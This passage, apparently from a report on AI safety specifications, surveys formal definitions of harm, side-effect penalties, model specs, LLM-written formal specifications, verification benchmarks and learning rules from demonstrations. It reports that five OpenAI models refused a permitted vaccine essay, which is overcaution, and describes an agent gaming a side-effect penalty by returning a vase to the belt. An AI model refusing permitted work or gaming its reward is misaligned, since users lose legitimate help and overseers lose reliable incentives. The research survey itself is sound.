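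No formula that uses only the causal model and the utilities can give both answers. Richens and colleagues also let the modeller choose which causal paths to count. They ignore the effect of the theft on the other thief, but include the effect of Alice's shot on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that the modeller can then tailor the result. But their own definition would need a similar choice, such as giving Bob a lower default utility when he is in Eve's hands.

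With a single default utility, an action can also count as harm when it seems harmless. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Eve clearly harms Bob, so the default has to be better than being robbed. But then Alice's decision also meets both conditions for harm, even though she had no obligation to Bob and didn't know about Eve.

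The two definitions also give different results for medical treatments. In Richens and colleagues' original example, two treatments each save 80% of patients, but their definition puts the harm at 0% for the first and 10% for the second. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, put the harms at 16% and 20%, because they compare each treatment with the other as well as with no treatment. The 16% are patients who die on the first treatment but would have survived on the second.

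This matters when a specification sets a fixed limit on harm. Suppose the 10 patients whom drug A saves are among the 30 whom drug B saves, and the default utility is survival. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, drug A harms the 20 patients whom only drug B would have saved, and drug B harms the 20 it kills. Giving no treatment harms the 30 whom drug B would have saved, so a 5% limit would forbid all three options. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the default action always has zero harm, so at least one option meets the limit.

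The definitions also differ in practice. Checking Beckers and colleagues' definition means searching through alternative actions and sets of facts to hold fixed, which is intractable in general. They expect models of harm to be small enough that this won't matter. Richens and colleagues answer that the search is intractable even for their own aripiprazole model, because doses and symptoms vary continuously.

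### Penalising side effects

Some researchers leave harm undefined and instead penalise a system for changing the world more than its task requires. In "Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues base the penalty on states that the system can no longer reach but could have if it had done nothing. In its simplest form, the penalty is the share of all states that the system has made unreachable.

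Suppose a model of a hospital room records only whether a pack of tablets is sealed, whether the curtain is open and whether the call button is within the patient's reach, which gives eight possible states. If a robot opens the pack to give the patient a tablet, it can never return to the four states with a sealed pack, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it moves the call button out of reach, the penalty is zero, because it could move the button back. The robot is therefore penalised for giving the patient a tablet they need, but not for leaving them unable to call a nurse, which they may also need to do.

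Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in "Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" (2019), uses a set of auxiliary goals. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) measure how well the system could achieve goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty is:

Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

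The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the system from acquiring power. In small simulated worlds, the system avoided several kinds of damage even when the auxiliary goals were randomly generated.

But suppose a robot's auxiliary goals are to reach the pharmacy and to reach the kitchen, and it can attain a value of 0.8 on each. Driving over a patient's foot changes neither value, so the penalty is zero. If a nurse hands the robot a badge that opens a shortcut to the pharmacy, accepting it raises one value to 0.9 and incurs a penalty of 0.1. The designer could add an auxiliary goal that depends on the state of patients' feet, but would then be listing harms again.

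Both methods also depend on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing from the start, the vase would have broken, so a penalty for departing from that outcome can encourage the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The researchers avoid this by asking only what would happen if the agent did nothing at the current step.

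### Conservative predicates

A specification can also rule out harm without defining it exactly. A conservative predicate *C* is a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary:

*C* ⇒ no harm of a given kind

In "Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment" (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Gabin Kolly report an example from David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A person's hearing is safe if the sound level stays below 80 decibels, and checking the level doesn't require understanding music. A proof of G(sound < 80 dB), which means the level is always below 80 decibels, therefore rules out hearing damage, provided the medical evidence behind the threshold is right.

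However, the rule forbids harmless and even useful things, such as a short 90-decibel fire alarm. It also covers only one kind of harm, since a robot can still quietly tell a patient to take the wrong dose. The engineers therefore need a predicate for each kind of harm, and each predicate forbids something besides the harm it is meant to prevent.

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, proposed in "An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI" (2022) that this approach could work for the largest dangers. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that there is a set of features of trajectories, each with a value of zero or less, that meets three conditions:

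- People can understand the features.
- If every feature is close to zero, humanity very probably avoids an existential catastrophe, such as extinction.
- Keeping every feature close to zero is feasible with technology that science can provide.

"Deontic" means concerned with duty. The system has to stay within limits, but nobody has to rank all the outcomes within those limits. The hypothesis is also much weaker than the claim that people can define harm, since the features could leave out most ordinary injuries and injustices.

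A formal definition of harm can cover physical dangers that nobody has imagined, because it can limit features of the world without naming what might change them. Limits on the composition of the air, for example, would cover any process that makes the air unbreathable. For physical dangers, this answers the objection that people can list only the catastrophes they have thought of. The answer is weaker for a gradual loss of political control, which could leave every physical quantity in its normal range.

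Features that cover social dangers are harder to write. Andrew Critch's "Boundaries" essays (2022) suggest describing a person or institution by the boundary between its inside and its surroundings. A rule could forbid an AI system from forcing its way across that boundary. Poisoning someone would break the rule, but so would emergency surgery on an unconscious patient. A fraudulent email might not break it, because the victim chooses to read and believe it.

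The hypothesis also requires the same list of features to be both sufficient and feasible. Adding a feature makes it more likely that the list rules out catastrophe, but can only reduce what the system is allowed to do. A list long enough to be convincing may leave the system unable to do anything worthwhile. Segerie and Kolly report a partial answer from Dalrymple, who was optimistic about finding conditions that ensure safety for a few weeks, until people find a better solution. A short period leaves less time for slow dangers to develop, but the system could still take actions whose effects appear after the period ends.

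### Doing nothing as the baseline

Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA limits harm relative to doing nothing, but the limit could apply to either of two quantities. If it applies to the increase in deaths, drug B passes, because it reduces the death rate from 50% to 40%. If it applies to the probability that a patient dies but would have lived without the drug, which is 20% for drug B, the drug fails any limit below 20%.

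Both versions give the wrong answer if doing nothing is harmful. Suppose an AI system controls ventilators for 100 patients who can't breathe unaided. If it does nothing, all 100 die. A careless system that loses 30 patients meets even a limit of zero, because those 30 would also have died if the system had done nothing. If nurses running the same machines would have lost only two patients, then at least 28 of the 30 deaths are harm relative to the nurses' care.

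For a moving machine, it isn't even clear what counts as doing nothing. It could mean that a self-driving car on a motorway keeps its current speed and steering, coasts, or brakes to a halt. In the example with Bob, keeping the current speed and steering means hitting the stationary car. Relative to that baseline, steering into the fence does no harm, even if an alert would have saved Bob from any injury.

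Richens and colleagues argue that the right default depends on the question. If guidelines require a doctor to give a treatment and the doctor withholds it, the natural comparison is with giving the treatment. For a bystander with no duty of care, the natural comparison is with doing nothing. A hospital's AI system is in the doctor's position, so its specification should include a comparison with standard care.

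A specification can use both baselines. Suppose drug A is the standard treatment, and the hospital limits harm to 5% relative to no treatment and 5% relative to drug A. Giving no treatment fails because 10 patients die who would have lived with drug A. Drug B fails because it kills 20 patients who would have recovered without it, so only drug A passes.

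## Can language models write the specification?

Definitions of harm and hand-written rules need expert work for each new setting. Language models could do some of this work. A model can read a rule in ordinary English and decide whether each action complies, which is Level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. It can also translate the rule into formulas for people to audit and a verifier to use, which is Level 5.

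Suppose a hospital gives its robot the rule "do not hurt anyone". If a language model judges whether each action follows the rule, the hospital depends on that judgement every time the robot moves. If the model instead translates the rule into a formal specification, people can check the translation for mistakes before the robot starts work.

### Behaviour documents

AI companies already write rules for their systems in English. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic publishes a similar document, called a constitution, for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior", where "formal" means official. The Model Spec sets out background values as well as explicit rules, all in prose. OpenAI uses it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance,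 and as a public reference that outsiders can criticise.

Developers mainly apply these documents during training. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and rewrites answers using a written principle. It also compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principle better, and the developers train the system on those choices. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, the system learns to reason about the text of the rules before it answers. Neither method checks a finished answer against the document, so a company that wants such a check must add a separate monitor.

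OpenAI has measured how often its models follow the Model Spec. The rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These tests cover personality and tone as well as harm, so many of the failures may be trivial. But to measure compliance, someone must also decide what the document requires in each test case, and this is often unclear.

### Cases where the rules conflict

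In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that model specs handle badly. They reasoned that clear guidance should lead models to respond similarly, so disagreement between models can reveal a contradiction or a gap in the spec.

The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. In further versions of each request, the user leaned towards one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

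Twelve models then answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers used this scale to score the actual answers. If *r*ᵢᵛ is the score of model *i* on value *v*, the disagreement on request *x* is the larger of two standard deviations:

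*D*(*x*) = max over the two values *v* of SD(*r*₁ᵛ, …, *r*₁₂ᵛ)

The researchers called disagreement high when *D* was at least 1.5, for example when half the models score 2 and the other half score 5. Most of the models disagreed substantially with one another on more than 70,000 requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested the five OpenAI models against the Model Spec to find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. They found a problem with all five answers for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Within the second group, the rate ranged from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest.

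Some of these requests exposed a contradiction. If a user asks for information that is useful for research but possibly dangerous, answering may break the safety rules, and refusing breaks the rule "assume best intentions". Searching only for disagreement between models can miss problems of this kind, because sometimes the models all respond the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec told them to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

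The judges also disagreed with one another. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of 5,000 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. Both are reasonable readings of a rule about being factual. A company that replaced o3 with Claude 4 Sonnet as its judge would reject about a third more answers under the same rules.

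Zhang and colleagues treat cases where all five models fail as evidence of faults in the document. Some of these failures could instead come from training flaws that the models share, or from the judges. If one judge's objection is enough to count as a failure, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. The researchers also designed the requests to create conflicts, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users run into one.

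### Translating a sentence into logic

A contradiction in an English document can go unnoticed, because the model always gives some answer. If the rules are formulas, a solver can report that no action satisfies them all. Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, describe a pipeline that produces such formulas for self-driving cars. For the hospital robot, the starting sentence could be "The robot may enter a patient's room only if a nurse has approved it." The pipeline would then work roughly as follows:

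1. A language model splits the sentence into conditions. There must be an approval, it must come from a nurse, it must concern the right room and it must come before the robot enters.
2. The model merges conditions that overlap.
3. It translates the result into first-order logic, a formal language with "for all" and "there exists", and briefly explains how it interpreted the sentence.
4. A solver checks that the rule is well formed, that it doesn't contradict existing rules and that it preserves the required safety properties.

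Let enter(*r*, *t*) mean that the robot enters room *r* at time *t*, and approve(*r*, *s*) mean that a nurse approves room *r* at time *s*. The model could reasonably write, for every *r* and *t*:

enter(*r*, *t*) → ∃*s* < *t*: approve(*r*, *s*)

Here ∃ means "there exists", so one approval is enough for all later visits. The model could just as reasonably require a new approval each time:

enter(*r*, *t*) → ∃*s* < *t*: (approve(*r*, *s*) ∧ no *u* with *s* < *u* < *t* and enter(*r*, *u*))

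Suppose a nurse approves room 12 in the morning, and the robot goes in at ten o'clock and again at midnight. The standing approval permits both visits, but the single-use approval permits only the first. The solver would accept either formula, since both are well formed and consistent. It could produce the midnight visit as an example of the difference only if someone had written both versions. The hospital can't simply choose the stricter formula, because that would keep the robot out if the patient collapsed at midnight and the robot was carrying a defibrillator.

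The pipeline must also check whether a set of conditions is enough to achieve the original goal. Rehan and colleagues have the language model judge this from the English versions, because models reason better in English than in logic. The solver shows that the rules are consistent, but the claim that they achieve the goal depends on the model's judgement. The researchers tried the pipeline on two driving scenarios as a proof of concept.

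The same ambiguity affects very simple programs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, giving 1, 3, 4. A formal statement settles which result the program must produce, but only the user knows whether that result is the right one.

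People who audit a translation can also miss errors in it. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists, *a* and *b*. It required the result to contain no repeats and to satisfy, for every *x*:

*x* ∈ result → (*x* ∈ *a* ∧ *x* ∈ *b*)

Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the formula never requires the result to contain anything. Replacing → with ↔, which means "if and only if", fixes the mistake. Level 5 depends on people noticing errors this small in hundreds of formulas, unless other checks can find them first.

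A small experiment suggests that people can work well with such tools if they stay closely involved. Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, asked seven people to translate mathematical statements and their proofs into a formal language. Each participant worked on three problems with AI tools and three without. The tools raised the probability of getting both statement and proof right by 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. Most participants wrote much of the translation themselves and rejected suggestions they thought inappropriate. The participant who left most of it to the AI had little experience of mathematics or the formal language, and solved only one problem. One person's result is weak evidence, and the tools have improved since, but a hospital that had a nurse approve formulas alone would also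 be relying on an inexperienced auditor.

### Benchmarks for specifications

Most tests of AI-written, formally verified software supply the specification, so the model has to write only a program and a proof. Verina and CLEVER, two benchmarks from 2025, give the model an English description and also score the specification it writes. Both use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

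CLEVER contains 161 small programming problems, each with a human-written reference specification. The AI system reads the English description of a problem, writes its own specification and has to prove that it is equivalent to the reference. It then has to write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. Verina checks whether a generated specification accepts correct behaviour and rejects incorrect behaviour. It first tries a prover based on a language model, but the prover usually can't settle the question, so Verina falls back on tests.

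In CLEVER's original evaluation, the best systems completed one problem out of 161. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated it with three newer AI agents and more time per problem. They counted a specification as valid if it was a defensible reading of the English, even if it didn't match the reference:

| Model behind the agent | Valid specification | Proved equivalent to the reference | Equivalent specification and proven program |
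|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 | 67 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 | 35 |

The specification counts include any problem that an agent solved in at least one of several attempts, and Claude had an extra round of attempts. Even so, the gap between valid and equivalent specifications is large for all three agents, and most of it comes from mistakes in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 human-written references were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings.

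In 48 of the 80 references, the author made a mistake in writing the idea in Lean. The most common mistake was to write "*P* and *Q*" instead of "if *P*, then *Q*". For example, someone might want to say that if a list isn't empty, the program returns its largest element. With "and", the formula also requires the list not to be empty, which no program can guarantee. In other references, the author misinterpreted the English description. Claude made few mistakes in writing ideas in Lean, but some of its specifications left out a constraint.

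These errors often went undetected when a proof succeeded. Claude proved programs correct against the flawed references for 34 problems, particularly where the error made the specification too weak. This is Smith's point about relative consistency, that a program and its specification can agree with each other and both be wrong. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed far more of the errors than trying to prove a program correct.

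On 13 further problems, the reference was sound but the AI systems had chosen a different, equally defensible reading. The readings most often differed on inputs at the edge of what the program should handle. Sosso and colleagues tried to match more references by asking Claude for every admissible reading of 105 problems. It wrote 290 specifications, but only 15 matched a reference, and these covered only 11 problems. Many of the remaining references were wrong, so the low match rate doesn't measure how well Claude reads English. But even on the 80 problems with sound references, the extra specifications raised the number of matches only from 61 to 65.

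The figures for valid specifications are less certain than those for the faulty references because the AI agents themselves judged whether a specification was valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's outputs, but CLEVER's creators confirmed only the faults in their own benchmark. The problems are also single functions, far simpler than a rule about injury. Among other benchmarks, according to Sosso and colleagues, VeriBench (2026) starts from Python programs instead of English, and VeriContest (2026) uses Rust, a language common in systems software.

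### Turning tests into specifications

AI systems can prove much more than these benchmarks suggest. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis in Lean with Claude's help. Within about a day, the groups that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library certified both the proof and the formal statement of what it proves. People can check that statement because it is short and mathematicians have known the hypothesis since 1859. Software usually has no comparable statement. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to specify how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it.

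In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in verifying software, reported a way to avoid writing specifications from scratch. Many developers test their programs by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. The developer writes a short piece of code, called a fuzz test, that passes each input to part of the program. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where other code calls into a library, across 123 open-source libraries.

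The property was that the entry point does not crash under stated conditions. If *C* is the set of conditions for one entry point, the theorem has this form:

for every input *x*: *C*(*x*) → running the entry point on *x* does not crash

A fuzzer can try millions of inputs, but the theorem covers every input that meets its conditions, which matters for rare failures. One error the project found, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Other errors included a counter that could make a program write outside its allotted memory while decompressing a file, a vulnerability in a widely used library for reading XML, and a logic error that let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. Claude also corrected errors and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

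Rocq, an independent proof checker, confirmed that the proofs established the specifications, so people didn't have to trust Claude's reasoning. They still have to accept several assumptions:

- The inputs meet the conditions in the proof.
- The program does only one thing at a time, without parallel threads.
- The program includes all its libraries in a single file, and doesn't load any when it starts.
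- The program runs on a RISC-V processor.
- Linux behaves as it does in the project's model.

The proofs are about machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the program correctly. But they don't cover the code that most laptops and phones run, because those devices use other kinds of processor with different machine code.

The specifications are also weak enough that an image decoder could satisfy them by returning a blank picture for every file, since it would never crash. Claude could write them at this scale partly because nearly every developer wants a library not to crash, and the fuzz tests already recorded where to check. A hospital has no similar set of tests for what its patients would consider harm.

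### Inferring a rule that nobody wrote down

Many software errors don't cause a crash. In a logic bug, the program breaks an invariant, which is a rule it should follow. One such rule is that a decoder must never report success on an incomplete file. Developers often leave these rules unstated, so anyone looking for a violation first has to infer the rule. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes an experiment that separated inferring the rule from looking for violations.

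Anthropic's researchers collected 21 logic bugs discovered between 2016 and 2026 in four pieces of software, including the database SQLite. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each repair. In the blind trials the model had only the code, and in the informed trials it also had the invariant. They ran each method three times per bug, and the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. They counted a bug as found if any input made the old and repaired versions behave differently.

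| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review, in which the model examines the code and tests its suspicions | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs, in which it reasons about whether the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which analyses many possible inputs at once | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 the model found by reading the code |

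The model could find an input that broke almost any rule it knew, but it found at most about half the bugs when it didn't know the rule. This suggests that it had more trouble working out what the developers intended than showing that the code did something else. Anthropic's researchers also concluded that forming the right hypothesis from the code alone is still difficult.

The comparison probably overstates the difficulty of inferring intent. A large program has many invariants, and the researchers gave the model the one that the code violated, so it learned roughly where to look as well as what the developers wanted. A fairer test would supply a long list of correct invariants, most of which the program obeys. If the model then found nearly all the bugs, its main difficulty in the blind trials must have been inferring the rules. If it found few, the main difficulty must have been searching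 for violations.

Newer models do better at blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because Claude Opus 5 and later models could recall eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Mythos 5.2 found 56% of these bugs, compared with 83% of the other 12. The improvement is still clear, but nine bugs are too few to measure it precisely.

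The model also had more evidence of intent than is usually available for writing a safety specification, because source code contains names, comments and thousands of earlier decisions that suggest what its developers wanted. But a model that infers the rule from a faulty program may write down what the program does instead of what it should do. In earlier work, Anthropic had an agent infer general properties that Python packages such as NumPy and Pandas should have, and then test for violations. The agent found real bugs, but the researchers checked its findings extensively by hand before reporting them to the developers.

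## Can a specification be learned from people?

A hospital porter follows many rules that he has never put into words. Even if nobody can write them down, an algorithm may be able to infer them from what he does, in the form of a reward function, a constraint (something he never does) or a logical formula.

The evidence also comes in several forms. In a demonstration, someone carries out the task while the system records it. A label marks one state or recording as acceptable or unacceptable, like the labels that trained the classifiers inside world models. In a comparison, someone watches two recordings, A and B, and picks the better one. Algorithms commonly assume that people pick A with probability:

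exp(*R*(A)) / (exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B)))

Here *R* is the recording's total reward and exp is the exponential function. If A scores two points more than B, people should pick A 88% of the time. The algorithm searches for the reward function that best fits the choices people made.

Inverse reinforcement learning does the same with demonstrations, looking for a reward function that explains the observed behaviour. The task is ambiguous because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Many methods therefore assume that people are noisily rational, so that they take better routes more often but not always. The probability of a route ξ is proportional to exp(*R*(ξ)). Under this assumption, a reward of zero would make the porter wander at random, so a few purposeful trips are enough to reject it.

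### Learning constraints

A safety rule often looks more like a ban than a reward. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the engineers already have a map and a reward function, such as "shorter routes are better", and look for the missing bans. If *C* is a set of bans, the probability of a route that obeys them is:

P(ξ | *C*) = exp(*R*(ξ)) / *Z*(*C*)

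*Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(*R*) over every route that obeys *C*, and routes that violate *C* have a probability of zero. Banning a route with a high *R* makes *Z* smaller, which raises the probability of every remaining route. The best ban therefore removes the routes people would most likely have taken if they were allowed, but none that people did take.

Suppose the porter can go straight past the X-ray room, for a reward of −4, or take a longer corridor, for −5. With no ban, he takes the longer corridor 27% of the time. The probability that he takes it on five trips in a row is then only 0.14%, but a ban on the X-ray route would make this certain.

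Taken literally, this method bans everything nobody demonstrated, because that makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. Scobee and Sastry instead add one small ban at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most probability, and stop when the next ban would barely improve the fit. Together, these bans remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

In a simulated grid, the method found several true constraints from 100 demonstrations but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle but missed some of the squares it covered and banned three that were clear.

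The missed diagonal points to a serious problem for safety. Porters never unplug a ventilator to free a socket, but they have no reason to, so their behaviour gives no evidence that doing so is forbidden. A robot that is low on charge might have a reason to unplug one.

The method also requires every demonstration to obey the rule. If one porter walks past the X-ray room, the algorithm can no longer learn that ban. As *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, the method gives all sets of constraints the same prior probability, so it starts out treating a ban on the X-ray route as no more likely than a ban on one arbitrary floor tile. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the approach to settings where actions have uncertain results, and its algorithm estimates how much risk the demonstrators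 tolerate.

### Learning formulas

Rules about the order of events require formulas rather than bans on single states. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that must reach a charging tile without touching lava and, if it steps in water, must dry itself before it charges. The paper's method searches a large pool of candidate formulas for the one that best explains the demonstrations.

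Let *p* be the share of attempts in which the teacher satisfies a formula, and *q* the share in which random actions would. After *n* demonstrations, a formula with *p* ≥ *q* gets a weight of roughly:

exp(*n* [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))])

A formula gets a large weight when the teacher satisfies it much more often than random actions would. It gets no weight when *p* is below *q*, because the teacher should do better than chance. Unlike Scobee and Sastry's method, this one can tolerate a teacher who sometimes fails.

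If the teacher satisfies the formula every time, the weight simplifies to (1/*q*)ⁿ. Five demonstrations of a rule that random actions satisfy half the time give a weight of 32. But if the teacher also happened to keep to a strip of tiles that random actions would follow only 1% of the time, the rule "stay on the strip" gets a weight of ten billion. The strictest rule that fits therefore gets the most weight, so the engineers have to keep accidental rules out of the pool.

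Formulas have two advantages over learned rewards. Engineers can learn the lava rule and the water rule separately and then join them with "and", whereas a sum of two rewards may trade one rule off against the other. Formulas also carry over better to new surroundings. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned a reward for the simpler task of charging while avoiding lava, which produced a safe route. When they removed one charging tile from the map, the same reward led the robot through the lava.

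*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later removed the need for a fixed pool. Its algorithm guesses which other behaviours the teacher would accept or reject, finds a task that fits those guesses, and repeats. In the paper's tests, it identified a task from one or two expert demonstrations.

### The wet patch

Very different rules can fit the same demonstrations. Suppose the porter shows the robot the way to the pharmacy five times, and each time he walks round a wet patch. He may be following a safety rule never to cross a wet floor, in which case he would go round every time. Or he may do it out of habit, in which case he would go round half the time. If the two explanations start out equally likely, each detour doubles the odds in favour of the safety rule. After five detours the odds are 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

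A third explanation is that the detour is quicker, perhaps because it avoids a slow automatic door. That also predicts the detour with certainty. If all three explanations start out equally likely, five trips leave the rule and the quicker route at about 49% each, and habit at 1.5%. A thousand more trips would all but eliminate habit but leave the other two equally likely. The 97% was right only if the rule and habit were the only possibilities.

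If a bed blocks the detour, a robot that has learned the rule waits, while a robot that has learned to take the quicker route drives through the water. An engineer could find out which explanation is right by checking whether the porter walks straight across once the floor has dried. If he does, the detour was not quicker.

Scobee and Sastry's method rules out the third explanation by assumption, because the engineers supply the reward, including how long each route takes. If they overlook the slow door, the method may report a safety rule that the porter doesn't have.

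### Inferring what irrational people want

Even watching the porter in every possible situation wouldn't fully reveal what he wants, because people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour π and contains all the person's biases. They prove that for every behaviour and every reward function there is a planner that connects them:

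for all π and *R*, there is a *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π

The proof takes one line: let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. For the porter, all of these descriptions therefore fit equally well:

- He wants to keep out of the water, and he acts rationally.
- He wants to walk in the water, and he always does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- He wants nothing at all, and he goes round mechanically.

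Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning the first description into the second takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner, so the two are about equally simple. The third description needs only the behaviour itself, so it is simpler than a realistic account of human wishes and biases, which is long. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

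If a system can't narrow down the possible reward functions, then whatever it does, its shortfall under at least one of them will be at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Nobody believes that the porter is trying to get wet, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this judgement doesn't come from observing him. They call it a normative assumption, and suggest that people must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Engineers could supply one, such as "porters usually achieve simple things that they want". That would rule out the second description, but they would then be writing part of the specification by hand.

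### A slightly wrong model of the person

Since engineers have to assume something about how people act, it matters how much a small error in that assumption can distort the result. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They proved several results about the standard models of human behaviour:

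- If the algorithm assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, nothing guarantees that the learned reward is within 0.5 of the true one.
- The same holds if it is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.
- If people are noisily rational, two reward functions with almost opposite rankings can produce almost identical behaviour, so a tiny error in observing that behaviour can lead to a huge error in the reward.
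- Being wrong about how noisy people's choices are does no damage, as long as the rest of the model is right.

The discount factor matters so much because some additions to the reward cancel out only at a particular discount factor. Suppose every state *s* has a number Φ(*s*), and γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) is added to the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′. With a discount factor of γ, these additions cancel along any trajectory except for a constant, so they don't affect behaviour. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.99 therefore can't detect them. If the person's real factor is 0.98, an extra 0.01 × Φ(*s*′) remains at each step, which can outweigh the rest of the reward because Φ can be arbitrarily large.

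These theorems concern the worst case over a very wide range of reward functions. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out strange reward functions might avoid some of the problems, provided the true reward isn't among them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a more hopeful result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so a better model of people would reliably give a better reward. Skalse and Abate reply that one of these conditions is hard to interpret, and that the paper leaves open whether it usually holds.

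Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) give some support to both sides. Assuming noisy rationality when the person was irrational in some other way made the inferences much worse. But in many cases, identifying the right kind of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, was enough, even if the assumed degree was wrong. Engineers would then need to know that the porter ignores distant consequences, but not exactly how distant.

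### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

So far the porter has done his job while the robot watched. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instead makes the person and the robot partners in a game. Both are rewarded according to the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore does best by finding out what the person wants, and the person has a reason to teach it.

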